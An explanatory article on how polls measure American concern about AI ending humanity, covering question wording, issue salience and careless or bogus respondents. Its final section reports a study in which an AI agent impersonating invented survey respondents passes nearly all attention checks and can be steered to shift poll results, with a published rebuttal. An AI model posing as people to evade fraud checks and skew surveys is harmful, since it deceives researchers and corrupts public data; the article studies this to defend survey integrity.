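The form of the question affects the headline figure most when polls ask about AI ending humanity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a Public First poll of 2,064 adults for Politico the same month, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The lowest figure comes from The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Jain (2026), the outlet's director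 of political data, reports this result in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

| Poll (2026) | Subject of the question | Answers counted in the headline | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | "Very concerned" (38%) and "somewhat concerned" (35%) | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Politico/Public First, September 13–15 | Advanced AI destroying humanity | "Almost certain" (17%), "significant" (20%) and "moderate" (26%) | 63% | The Express Tribune |
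| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, autumn | Human extinction | High risk | 33% | ABC News |
| The Argument, May 29–June 3 | Humanity going extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% | Jain |

Concern is the easiest of these to express because it depends on how bad a disaster would be as well as how likely it is. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at one in a hundred can sensibly be "somewhat concerned". The words "could potentially" also make it easier to agree. So Quinnipiac's 73% is not the share of Americans who expect AI to threaten human survival.

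The choice of answer options matters too. Quinnipiac offered two degrees of concern and two of unconcern. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports that 69% were concerned about AI dominating humans, but its respondents could choose from three degrees of concern (somewhat, very and extremely) and only one of unconcern. Twenty-eight percent chose "somewhat" and 21% chose "extremely". For someone who felt a little uneasy, the only option milder than "somewhat concerned" was "not at all".

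Landymore (2026) based the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* on a Politico poll that asked about risk, not fear. The largest group in that majority rated the risk "moderate", which doesn't show that they were terrified. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none. The 17% who chose "almost certain" may have meant that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or that it almost certainly could.

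Timing may explain part of the gap between the polls. The Argument polled more than three months before the two September surveys, which followed a burst of warnings about AI. One came the day before Politico's poll began, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow. But the share of people who told Quinnipiac they expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed between March and September, so the warnings did not make every opinion about AI more negative.

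When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing it. A policymaker who read only the 73% might conclude that the public wants protection mainly from autonomous AI.

### How much does the worry matter?

Only 6% of voters surveyed by The Argument listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all those surveyed thought extinction from AI was likely but did not list AI as a top-two issue.

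In these figures, voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to rank it as a leading issue. If 27% thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without ranking AI, then about 2% did both, or roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Another 4% of voters ranked AI but did not think extinction likely, which is between 5% and 6% of the remaining 73%. The 7% and the 5% to 6% are both rough because the survey figures are rounded.

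Pollsters have three main ways of measuring salience, and they differ in how much help they give the respondent.

Few people bring up AI when a question doesn't mention it. Every month Gallup's telephone interviewers ask adults to name the most important problem facing the country, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. Gallup (2026) reports that "Advancement of computers/technology" stayed below 0.5% from January to July, except in April, when it reached 1%. In July, 28% named the government or poor leadership and 12% named immigration. Gallup might have filed an answer like "robots taking our jobs" under unemployment, but only 1% gave any answer in that category in July. In June, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important political issue in a few words. The results had no separate category for AI, and "other" came to 6%, so at most 6% can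 have mentioned it.

A closed list reminds people of issues they might have forgotten. In Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,004 likely voters chose the biggest issue facing the country from a list of 16 in random order, then the second biggest from the remaining 15. This method is quick, but an issue missing from the list scores nothing, and an issue everyone ranks third looks the same as one nobody cares about.

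Forced-choice ranking deals with that problem. The pollster shows people a few issues at a time, asks which matters more, and repeats this with different combinations until every issue can be ranked. This method can detect movement among low-ranked issues long before they reach anybody's top two. Blue Rose Research placed AI 29th of 39 issues in its deck, whose latest polls date from March 2026, but found that it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. The ranking doesn't show how far apart the issues are, though, so a small gain in importance could lift AI by one place or by ten.

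ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) dismisses the deck as a Democratic messaging document because its last slide compares how much different messages increase support for Democrats. The objection has force against some of the questions and messages, including a test message that told voters AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, but less against the ranking. A firm that wants Democrats to campaign on AI has a motive to show AI rising, but no obvious motive to place it 29th. Gallup's open question and The Argument's poll, which came later, also found low salience.

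### Why don't worried people rank AI higher?

The Argument's own explanation, from Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, is that people can see worrying possibilities without giving them much weight while the danger is still theoretical. They argue that this could change quickly if AI starts to affect people's lives. As evidence, they point out that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two with the most exposure to AI. Jain also compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights nationwide, was unpopular before it happened, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans afterward.

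The automation result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because voters may have other reasons to protect factory workers. One case of opinion hardening after an event is also little evidence of how often this happens. An older poll supports the explanation more directly. In April 2023, YouGov found that 51% of Americans thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years, but only 18% thought so for the next ten years. Someone who expects extinction in a few centuries has good reason to care more about current problems such as rent.

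Another possibility is resignation. People may believe that AI will end humanity and that neither they nor the government can prevent it, so they vote on something else. This would fit Quinnipiac's finding that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But in Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue it. In Quinnipiac's, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. People who had given up would have less reason to choose these options, although choosing one in a poll takes little effort. A survey could test for resignation directly by asking people who think extinction is likely whether anything could prevent it, then checking whether those who say no rank AI lower as a voting issue.

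The least flattering explanation is that many people had no opinion about extinction and made one up when the pollster asked. The political scientist Philip Converse compared interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 and found that many changed sides on policy questions in a way that looked almost random. Interviewing the same people twice about AI would be the best test of this explanation. Without such interviews, the evidence comes from comparing what people say about a danger before and after a pollster names it.

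### Worry that appears when a pollster names it

In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Critics objected that earlier questions had primed people, one by asking whether AI would overtake human intelligence and another by quoting an open letter about "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov then polled another 1,000 people without asking those questions first. It also let them say that extinction from AI was impossible, as 10% did, and listed AI alongside eight other possible causes. Again 46% were concerned, so the earlier questions had made little difference.

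The second poll turned up something stranger. Before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about each cause:

| Cause | At least somewhat concerned (April 2023) |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
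| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

Anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end the human race should also be concerned that the human race will end, so concern about extinction in general should be at least as common as concern about any specific cause. Instead, it was 23 points lower than concern about nuclear weapons. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a detailed story more probable than the broader event that includes it. Naming a cause gives people something to picture, and picturing it creates new concern.

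The same thing happened in 2026 with a more ordinary fear, losing a job. In Blue Rose's survey of March 11, 52% were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job in the next year. When the question added "because of artificial intelligence", 56% were concerned.

So some of the worry about AI in any poll exists because the pollster mentioned AI. In the 2023 list, a quarter of people were concerned about alien invasion, and one in ten about all nine causes. Some of those people were probably not reading the questions.

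But the answers are not random. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those over 65, while the two groups were equally concerned about nuclear weapons. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. People answering without any thought would not have produced these patterns. A person may well make up an answer about extinction on the spot, but base it on lasting attitudes to technology, to the companies that build it, or to the politicians who favor those companies. The poll then measures something closer to those attitudes than to a considered forecast.

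The 2023 poll also gives a reason to treat worry and anger as separate feelings. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But Gallup found that among Gen Z, the people who never used AI were the angriest. The surveys are three years apart and cover different ages, and frequent users in 2023 may simply have been younger. Even so, an index that combined anger and worry could stay flat while the two moved in opposite directions.

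### Putting a number on the risk

Because "likely" and "concerned" are vague, a pollster might ask for a probability instead. The answers then depend heavily on the response format.

A striking example is a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered in percent, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they answered in the form "1 in X", beside examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the EA Forum, calculates that the first figure is 750,000 times the second.

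Percentages push small estimates up because most people answer in whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1%. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 must either say zero or overstate it a hundredfold. Buttons marked 0%, 10%, 20% and so on would make this worse, since the smallest choice above zero is 10%. A slider that starts in the middle would encourage people to answer near there. The "1 in X" format pushes estimates down. Its examples show people what very small chances look like, and being struck by lightning is so rare that an answer near it will be tiny. Neither median is the public's true estimate, because most people have never worked one out.

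An author of a later report by the institute replied to the post that the gap reflects the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities and should not be treated as an ordinary effect of wording. The distinction is fair, since nobody would expect a similar gap in a question about tomorrow's rain. But polls about extinction still have this problem, because people's estimates of its probability may be very low.

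Question wording affects experts' answers too. The EA Forum post cites a survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the median predicted date for AI matching human abilities differed by 69 years between two versions of the question. The main difference was that one version asked about "tasks" and the other about "occupations".

A stated probability is therefore a poor guide to how large the public thinks the risk is, but it can still show differences between groups or changes over time if the pollster keeps the format the same. If the format inflates everyone's answers by a similar amount, a rise from one year to the next still means that something has changed. That is why YouGov's 19-point rise among liberals is informative, even though we don't know what chance of extinction a "somewhat concerned" liberal has in mind.

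## How do careless respondents distort the results?

Some poll respondents answer without reading the questions. As an earlier example showed, mistaken answers barely change the figure for a common attitude but can triple the figure for a rare one. Careless respondents can also make young people look far more extreme than older people even when the two groups think alike.

### The formula

Let *p* be the share of people who would say yes to a question if everyone answered it properly. Let *c* be the share of respondents who answer carelessly, and *q* the chance that a careless answer counts as a yes. Then

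observed share = (1 − c) × p + c × q

Careful respondents supply the first part of the sum and careless respondents the second.

Suppose 2% of people approve of some extreme act and 6% of a poll's respondents are careless. The careful 94% contribute 0.94 × 2, or about 1.9 points, to the measured approval rate. If the careless respondents pick yes or no at random, they contribute 0.06 × 50, or 3 points. The poll then shows 4.9% approval, and about three in five of the people who appear to approve answered carelessly. The error grows when more of the answer options count as approval. If four of the five options express some degree of approval, a random click counts as approval 80% of the time, and the poll shows 6.7%.

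Now suppose 60% of people think AI is moving too fast. With the same 6% of careless respondents and a q of 0.5, the poll would show 59.4%, and no reader would notice the difference.

Subtracting p from both sides shows why:

error = c × (q − p)

The error can't be larger than c, the share of careless respondents, so if 6% of respondents are careless, they can't move any result by more than 6 points. A headline figure of 57% would still be a majority after an error of that size, but the error could account for all of a 2% figure. There is no error when careless respondents say yes as often as everyone else.

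### Which answers careless people pick

The value of q depends on the question. Someone who picks two issues at random from Puck's list of 16 voting issues will pick AI one time in eight, so careless respondents add little to AI's score. Verasight's question about AI dominating humans had four options, three of which expressed some degree of concern, so a random click counted as concern 75% of the time. Careless respondents hardly changed that result either, because 69% of all respondents were concerned, which is close to the rate for random clicks.

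Many careless respondents give positive answers rather than clicking at random, though. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, examined more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources for Pew. They counted respondents as bogus for taking the survey more than once, saying they lived outside the United States, repeatedly writing irrelevant answers, or approving of everything. Of these respondents, 78% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of Barack Obama's health care law.

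Part of this follows from how bogus respondents were defined, since approving of everything was one of the warning signs. But the other bogus respondents also tended to approve. Among those who took the survey more than once and did not approve of everything, 80% approved of the health care law, compared with about half of the public. Some people wrote "Great product" in answer to unrelated questions, perhaps because they assumed every survey was market research.

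Removing the bogus respondents lowered the share who thought the country was heading in the right direction by 2 points in three opt-in panels and by 4 points in a sample from a website where people do small paid tasks. In one of the panels, 6% of respondents were bogus, and the share was 39% with them and 37% without. Solving the formula for q gives about 0.7, but because those figures are rounded, q could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.85.

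This lean towards positive answers can push polls on AI in either direction. A person who always picks the positive option will "agree" that AI makes them angry, which makes the backlash look larger, and will "favor" a data center near home, which makes it look smaller. That could partly explain why Milltown Partners, which recruited from online panels, found 38% support for a nearby data center while Gallup found 27%. But if 27% is the true figure and q is 0.8, careless respondents would have to make up about a fifth of Milltown's sample to produce the whole gap, so they probably explain some of it at most.

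Tick-box lists work differently, because a person in a hurry can leave most boxes empty. This kind of carelessness makes q very small and pushes results down. In an early survey about AI, the research group GovAI asked 2,000 Americans to tick technologies on a list, and people who seemed inattentive, judging by how long they took, ticked fewer. YouGov's 47% who ticked "concerned" could therefore be slightly too low.

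### Why young respondents look extreme

The share of careless respondents can differ between groups within the same poll. Suppose 2% of both young and old people approve of an extreme act, and 80% of careless respondents in each group say they approve (q = 0.8). If 15% of the young respondents are careless, the poll shows 13.7% approval among the young. If 2% of the old respondents are careless, it shows 3.6% among the old. The young would appear almost four times as likely to approve, even though the two groups have the same views.

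The numbers in this example are realistic. In Pew's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (Mercer and Lau, 2023), respondents from opt-in samples and probability panels answered 16 yes-or-no questions, many about uncommon things such as receiving workers' compensation. In the opt-in samples, 15% of under-30s said yes to at least ten of them, compared with 1% of under-30s on the probability panels. Among opt-in respondents aged 65 and over, only a fraction of a percent did. Between 15% and 18% of young opt-in respondents also said they had received three or four different government benefits in the past year. In official statistics, no more than 0.2% of any group had.

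Most of these people are probably not young. Someone who lies about receiving benefits in order to finish a survey and collect a reward may also lie about their age. Researchers often look for young people, so respondents may claim to be 22 to avoid being rejected. Some may also have chosen a recent birth year out of laziness, because the survey's menu had recent years at the top and claiming to be older meant scrolling further. Mercer and Lau call these explanations speculative because the study could not observe why people answered as they did.

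Pew tested for false answers more directly in February 2022 by asking 569 opt-in respondents whether they had a license to operate a class SSGN submarine, a type of nuclear submarine. Yes was the answer from 12% of those who said they were under 30, and from 24% of those who said they were Hispanic, compared with 2% of everyone else. The true share of Americans with such a license rounds to zero, so p is 0 and the formula reduces to c × q. If q was 0.8, a c of 15% gives the 12% found among young respondents. That 12% is rough, because a sample of 569 probably had little more than a hundred young people in it, which would mean a margin of error of about 6 points.

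Weighting cannot fix this, and it can make the error bigger. In the weighting example earlier, adults under 30 made up 10% of the sample and 20% of the population, so the pollster counted each of them twice. With the approval rates above, 13.7% for adults under 30 and 3.6% for older adults, the poll shows 4.6% approval among all adults before weighting and 5.6% after. The true figure is 2%. In *Exploring the Assumption That Online Opt-in Respondents Are Answering in Good Faith*, a lecture on Pew's work, Kennedy explained that better statistical models can correct for genuine but unusual respondents, but not for people who are not who they say they are.

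### The Holocaust poll

In December 2023, an opt-in poll that YouGov ran for The Economist found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. A month later, Pew put the question, with the same wording and format, to 5,140 members of its probability panel. Only 3% of under-30s agreed, the same share as in every other age group, so Pew did not find the age gap seen in the opt-in poll.

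Pew Research Center would not have worded the question that way. People tend to agree with statements, the phrase "is a myth" is ambiguous, and some respondents may have taken offense and answered in anger. But those faults were in both polls, so they can't explain why the results differed.

YouGov's own account supports Pew's. *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science*, published by Undark, reports that YouGov's chief scientist, Douglas Rivers, said the team had relaxed its standards for people under 30 to get enough of them, and that about half of that group should have been excluded. If half were careless and the true figure was 3%, then 37% of the careless half must have agreed with the statement, which is close to the 40% that random clicking would produce if two out of five options counted as agreement.

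The same poll also shows that enough careless answers can distort estimates of common attitudes. In it, 48% of under-30s said abortion should be always illegal or illegal except in special circumstances, while Pew found 23%. This 25-point error was larger than the 17-point error on the Holocaust question, but it drew less attention because a doubled estimate of a familiar opinion is less startling than a sevenfold overestimate of a rare one.

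So any figure from an opt-in survey on young people's views of AI warrants caution, even when the view is common. Gallup's finding that 31% of Gen Z are angry about AI is more reliable because it comes from a probability panel.

### Careless, paid or joking

Estimates of the careless share vary widely. Kennedy and colleagues found that 4% to 7% of respondents in opt-in sources were bogus, compared with 1% in panels recruited by mail. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports that 18% of people in 11,114 opt-in interviews from November 2024 claimed at least one thing that was almost certainly false. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* cites a pollster who had 30% of respondents flagged in 2020, despite using the industry's standard protections.

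Much of this variation comes from how each study defines a careless respondent. Kennedy and colleagues required strong evidence, such as several nonsensical written answers, while Mercer flagged anyone who gave a single impossible answer. Mercer's method can also flag careful people who make a mistake. If careful respondents clicked the wrong answer 1% of the time, about 4% of them would fail at least one of the four questions. Surveys also draw respondents from different sources, and sellers differ in how much they check respondents beforehand. This variation is a reason to doubt the "lizardman's constant", the popular idea that about 4% of respondents will give a nonsense answer to any question. Careless respondents add c × q to the measured share holding a rare view, and both c and q change from survey to survey.

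Surveys about drinking bleach show how much a small share of careless respondents can distort results. In June 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported from an opt-in survey that 4% of Americans had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to avoid COVID-19, which would be about 10 million people. Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, repeated the survey twice, with 600 and 688 people, and got 4% both times. They also added questions to catch careless respondents, and 6% of the first sample said they had suffered a fatal heart attack.

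In the second sample, twelve people who passed those questions reported swallowing or gargling a cleaning product. When asked whether they had meant to give that answer, only three said yes, and two of them said they had done it by accident. The third claimed to be a 20-year-old with four children who weighed 1,900 pounds, and described the cleaning method as "YXgyvuguhih". That left no credible report of anyone doing it on purpose. Most people reported cleaning their homes more often, but careless respondents were less likely to say so. The formula predicts this pattern, since careless answers raise estimates of rare behavior and lower estimates of common behavior. Some of the researchers work for CloudResearch, which sells tools for screening out bad respondents, but anyone can check the reasoning case by case.

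Other people lie for fun. In a large American study of adolescents, 253 people wrote that they had used an artificial limb for more than a year, but in-person interviews could confirm only two. The political scientist Sunshine Hillygus, who wrote *Why So Serious?* (2018) with Jesse Lopez, told Undark that "survey trolls" made up more than half of those who claimed to believe in Pizzagate and other conspiracies. Pizzagate was a false story about a child trafficking ring in a Washington pizzeria.

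Jokers read the question, which makes them harder to catch than people who click at random. They may also deliberately pick the most shocking answer, which would bring q close to 1 on the questions where p is close to 0. For example, a teenager who falsely claims to have an artificial limb would probably also claim to have sabotaged a data center.

### Links between answers

Careless respondents can also make two unrelated opinions look related. Suppose 1,000 people answer a poll, and 940 of them are careful. Of the careful ones, 30% are angry about AI and 2% approve of sabotage, and the angry are no more likely to approve than the rest. Of the 60 careless respondents, 48 say yes to both questions and 12 say no to both.

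The poll then has 330 people who say they are angry, and 54 of them (16%) approve of sabotage. Of the 670 who say they are not angry, 13 (2%) approve. The 48 respondents who said yes to everything produced this entire difference, but readers would conclude that anger about AI makes people eight times as likely to approve of sabotage.

Litman and colleagues found this effect in real data. In their first sample, dangerous cleaning habits accounted for 27% of the variation in health symptoms among the careless respondents, but only 3.5% among the others. False links are a bigger threat to research on the backlash than an inflated headline percentage, because they can go unnoticed when every percentage looks plausible.

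### Catching careless respondents

The oldest remedy is the attention check, a question with a known right answer. Kennedy and colleagues told respondents to choose "Silver" to show they were paying attention, and 84% of the bogus respondents did. Another common check, removing people who finish too fast, missed 87% of the bogus respondents. These checks catch people who aren't reading, but people who take surveys for money read enough to pass and get paid.

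Impossible items work better because they catch people who say yes to whatever might qualify them for a reward. Mercer's survey asked about a made-up social network called Fizzypress, payments from a government agency that closed in 1920, a visit to the International Space Station, and service on a rare class of icebreaker. Between 6% and 10% of respondents claimed each one. Those who claimed at least one said yes to fewer than two of the four on average, so most were not simply saying yes to everything.

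Good impossible items are hard to write. In its submarine survey, Pew also asked whether people had bought a private jet, climbed a peak in the Karakoram mountains, learned to cook halusky or played jai alai in the past week. A few honest people may well have learned to cook halusky, an eastern European dumpling dish. People can also say they believe in an invented event for reasons other than carelessness. Slate Star Codex's *Bush Did North Dakota* (2020) reports that in a 2016 survey of Americans, 33% believed in a government cover-up of a North Dakota crash that never happened, more than the 24% who believed in one about the moon landing. Some of the 33% were probably careful people who assume that governments hide things.

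Mercer compared impossible items with two newer methods. CloudResearch's automatic prescreening tests people and their devices before the survey starts. In voter-file matching, respondents give their name and address, and only those found in a national voter database stay in the sample.

| Method | Share of respondents removed | Yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, all adults | The same, ages 18–29 | Problematic written answers |
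|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 10% | 12% |
| Impossible items | 18% | 1% | 2% or less | 7% |
| Prescreening | 48% | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| Voter-file matching | 64% | 12% | 25% | About 12% |

Source: Mercer.

Screening with impossible items worked nearly as well as prescreening and removed far fewer people. Voter-file matching made the sample worse. Half of the sample refused to give a name and address, and those people were mostly honest. Only 3% of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give their details. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched, possibly someone else's.

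Removing suspected bogus respondents does not always make a sample more accurate, which is a problem for every detection method. In Mercer's results, removing them made the estimate of the 2024 presidential vote worse, because it increased an existing overstatement of Democratic support. Bogus respondents tended to say that they had voted for the winner, Trump, and their false answers had offset part of that overstatement.

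### Reversing the question

A pollster can also keep careless respondents in the sample and try to cancel out their effect. The simplest way is to give half the sample a statement and the other half its reverse, as in tests for acquiescence, and then average the two results. Acquiescence also inflates measured belief in conspiracy theories, according to *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions*.

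In the earlier example, 2% of people approved of an extreme act, and 6% of respondents were careless and said yes 80% of the time. If half the sample sees the statement "this act is acceptable", 6.7% of them agree. The other half sees "this act is unacceptable", so disagreeing counts as approval. Careless respondents disagree only 20% of the time, so measured approval in this half is 3.1%. The average is 4.9%, the same as if careless respondents had clicked at random. Reversing the statement for half the sample removes the error caused by their tendency to say yes, but not the error caused by random answers. The estimate is still more than double the true 2%.

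### Working backwards from an impossible item

Solving the formula for p gives

p = (observed share − c × q) / (1 − c)

A pollster who knew c and q could recover the true share from the observed 6.7% by subtracting 4.8 points and dividing by 0.94, which gives 2%. In practice nobody knows c or q, but an impossible item in the same format measures c × q, because its true share is zero. If 4.8% of respondents say yes to the impossible item, subtracting that from 6.7% gives 1.9%, close to the true 2%.

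Subtracting the impossible item only works if careless respondents say yes to both questions at the same rate. Suppose they say yes to the extreme act 80% of the time but to the impossible item only 50% of the time. Then 3% of all respondents say yes to the impossible item, and the subtraction gives 3.7% instead of 2%. The two questions should therefore have the same answer options and look equally believable to someone skimming. Subtraction also makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the corrected figure is more than a percentage point, which is large for an estimate of 1.9%.

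Atsusaka and Stevenson (2020), in *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents*, use this idea to correct the crosswise model, a method for asking about things people would rather hide. Respondents see two statements, such as "I would be willing to bribe a police officer" and "My mother was born in October, November or December". They say only whether exactly one is true, or whether both or neither are. Nobody can tell from the answer whether a particular person would pay a bribe. But about a quarter of mothers were born in those months, so if 65% answer "both or neither", the share willing to bribe must be about 20%.

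The instructions are confusing, and researchers estimate that between 12% and 30% of people answer at random. Suppose 2% of people would pay a bribe and 20% of respondents click at random. The method then gives an estimate of 11.6%, because it estimates a rate of 50% among the random clickers. Atsusaka and Stevenson add a second pair of statements, one of them about a sensitive act whose true frequency the researcher already knows. The researcher can use the answers to that pair to work out how many people are clicking at random, but not who they are.

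### Who is left after the careless are gone

Removing careless respondents changes who is in the sample. If people with less time, schooling or patience are more likely to fail the checks, and they also have different views of AI, the cleaned sample underrepresents their views. Atsusaka and Stevenson object that the usual practice of dropping these respondents gives an unbiased result only if attentiveness is unrelated to the attitude being studied, which they consider a strong assumption.

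Some of Mercer's evidence supports the objection. Prescreening flagged people with no more than a high school education 13 points more often than college graduates, mostly because of poor written answers, and some of those people may have been honest but bad at writing. Matching to voter files removed people who would not share their address with a pollster. They are probably among the people most suspicious of technology companies, so a poll on AI needs to include them.

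Dropping careless respondents leaves out their opinions, but keeping them doesn't represent those opinions either, because a random click contains no information about what the person thinks. Suppose 2% of careful respondents approve of an extreme act, and 6% of careless ones would approve if they stopped to think. If 20% of the sample is careless, the true figure is 2.8%. Dropping the careless respondents gives 2%, which is 0.8 points too low. Keeping them gives 11.6%, which is 8.8 points too high, if half of them click "approve". For a rare view, dropping them distorts the result less unless their real opinions are very different from those of careful respondents. For a common view, the two errors can be about the same size, so there is less reason to drop anyone.

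Reweighting the remaining respondents, as Mercer did after each method, restores the balance of age and education but not the balance of patient and impatient people within each group. Atsusaka and Stevenson's correction partly avoids this problem because it doesn't discard honest people by mistake, but the views it recovers are still those of the people who answered properly. The objection doesn't apply to respondents who are outside the country or may be AI systems, since they don't belong in a poll of Americans.

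Pollsters could settle much of the argument by publishing results both with and without the people who failed the checks, such as those who claimed to have visited the Space Station. If the two figures are close, the argument makes little difference. If a figure falls from 12% to 3% when those people are removed, readers should know that most of it came from them.

### Paying for a random sample

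Probability panels avoid most of the problem because people can't volunteer for them, so nobody can join repeatedly under different names. But they are expensive. According to Undark, a response to a short opt-in survey can cost as little as a dollar, and one from a high-quality random sample 50 to 500 times as much. A possible compromise, proposed in *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help detect bad data in online opt-in samples* by the survey firm SSRS, is to use a probability sample to help find the bad cases in a cheaper opt-in sample.

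Probability polls aren't worth the extra money for some questions. Sides (2024), in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, points out that opt-in polls did better than probability polls in the 2020 presidential election. The formula makes this less surprising, because each candidate had roughly half of the vote, and careless answers that also split roughly in half would barely have moved the result. Probability panels also have faults, such as including too many politically active people. The three that Mercer and Lau tested overstated turnout in that election by 8 or 9 points. Sides advises distrusting particular findings rather than whole methods, especially findings that involve both a small group and a controversial subject.

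Even a probability panel isn't accurate enough by itself to measure the rarest views. If 1% of its respondents are careless and 80% of those report holding a view (q = 0.8), a view that 2% of people hold will appear to have 2.8% support, and one that 0.5% hold will appear to have 1.3%. Researchers who measure support for political violence therefore test for carelessness in good samples as well as bad ones.

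## Do AI systems answer surveys in people's place?

Most checks for careless respondents work because careless people don't read the questions. But an AI agent, a program in which a language model operates a web browser or other software by itself, processes every word. People who take surveys for money have a reason to use one, and so does anyone who wants to skew a poll's result. Researchers agree that agents can complete surveys but disagree about how often they do.

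### An agent that passes the checks

The best-known demonstration is in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) by Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College. He built an agent on OpenAI's o4-mini. For each run, he gave it about 500 words of general instructions and a new invented person to play, with an age, race, education, income, home state and party. The agent kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent with them. Westwood ran each main test 300 times.

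Across 20 attention checks, the agent made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed an impossible experience such as visiting the moon, so questions about impossible experiences, which work well for catching careless people, would not screen it out. Its answers were also consistent with each other. The rent it reported rose with income, and when it answered as people over 65, it reported about three children on average but no time spent at children's sports events.

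Instructions could steer the answers. Without any, 38% of the invented people preferred the Republican candidate for president in 2028. After Westwood told the agent to favor Republicans, 97% did, although the share identifying with each party hardly changed.

Westwood then calculated how many fake respondents it would take to mislead a poll. He used seven national polls, with an average of 1,599 respondents, from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. Adding between 10 and 52 fake respondents who all backed the trailing candidate would have changed the leader. Adding 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

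These numbers are small because the race was close. Each fake answer, whether from an AI or a person, adds one vote for the trailing candidate, so the number needed is roughly the leader's margin in respondents. One percentage point of 1,599 people is about 16, so 10 to 52 fake answers correspond to leads of about 0.6 to 3.3 points.

Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) goes further than the paper when it says that Westwood tested every detection method in use and all of them failed. To save time, Westwood generated the answers directly from the language model, without the part of the agent that fills in survey pages, and showed the full process only as an example. He did not send the agent into a commercial panel, where it would have needed an account and an invitation. He writes that he is not claiming AI respondents dominate online panels, and that samples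 drawn from addresses or random telephone numbers are probably immune.

### The objections

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's study claims too much. The five are David Rothschild (Microsoft Research), Soubhik Barari (NORC), Trent Buskirk (Old Dominion University), Andrew Gordon (Prolific) and Sunshine Hillygus (Duke University). Prolific runs one of the online panels that academic researchers use most. The reply discloses that Gordon works for Prolific and that Rothschild used to advise it. They submitted the reply in February 2026 to *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's study. The journal rejected it in May, and they published it unchanged.

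Their main complaint is that Westwood blurs three things: people using a chatbot to help them write an answer, people giving an agent a link and letting it complete the survey, and agents that might work inside a panel without any human involvement. Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey it has been given. Staying in a panel is much harder, they say, because an agent would need a believable history as well as good answers. Companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep a lasting identity for each member, examine devices, compare behavior across surveys and look for unusual patterns in whole groups.

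The reply also objects to a follow-up by Westwood and Samuel Frederick, which reported "real and substantial" contamination after looking for AI use on one platform through typing speed and pasting. The reply points out that researchers already have tested ways to discourage people from using chatbots, and finds no sign that Westwood and Frederick used any before counting. If they didn't, their rate is higher than a typical researcher would see. The reply adds that the follow-up lacks the questionnaire, the sampling method and the analysis, and that Westwood withheld the code for the original study. Without these, it argues, nobody can tell contamination from a fault in the method. Its writers want studies of whether AI agents can maintain identities in real panels without leaving detectable traces, and in large enough numbers to change results. Until then, they fear that exaggerated warnings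 will harm sound survey methods and divert money from more serious problems.

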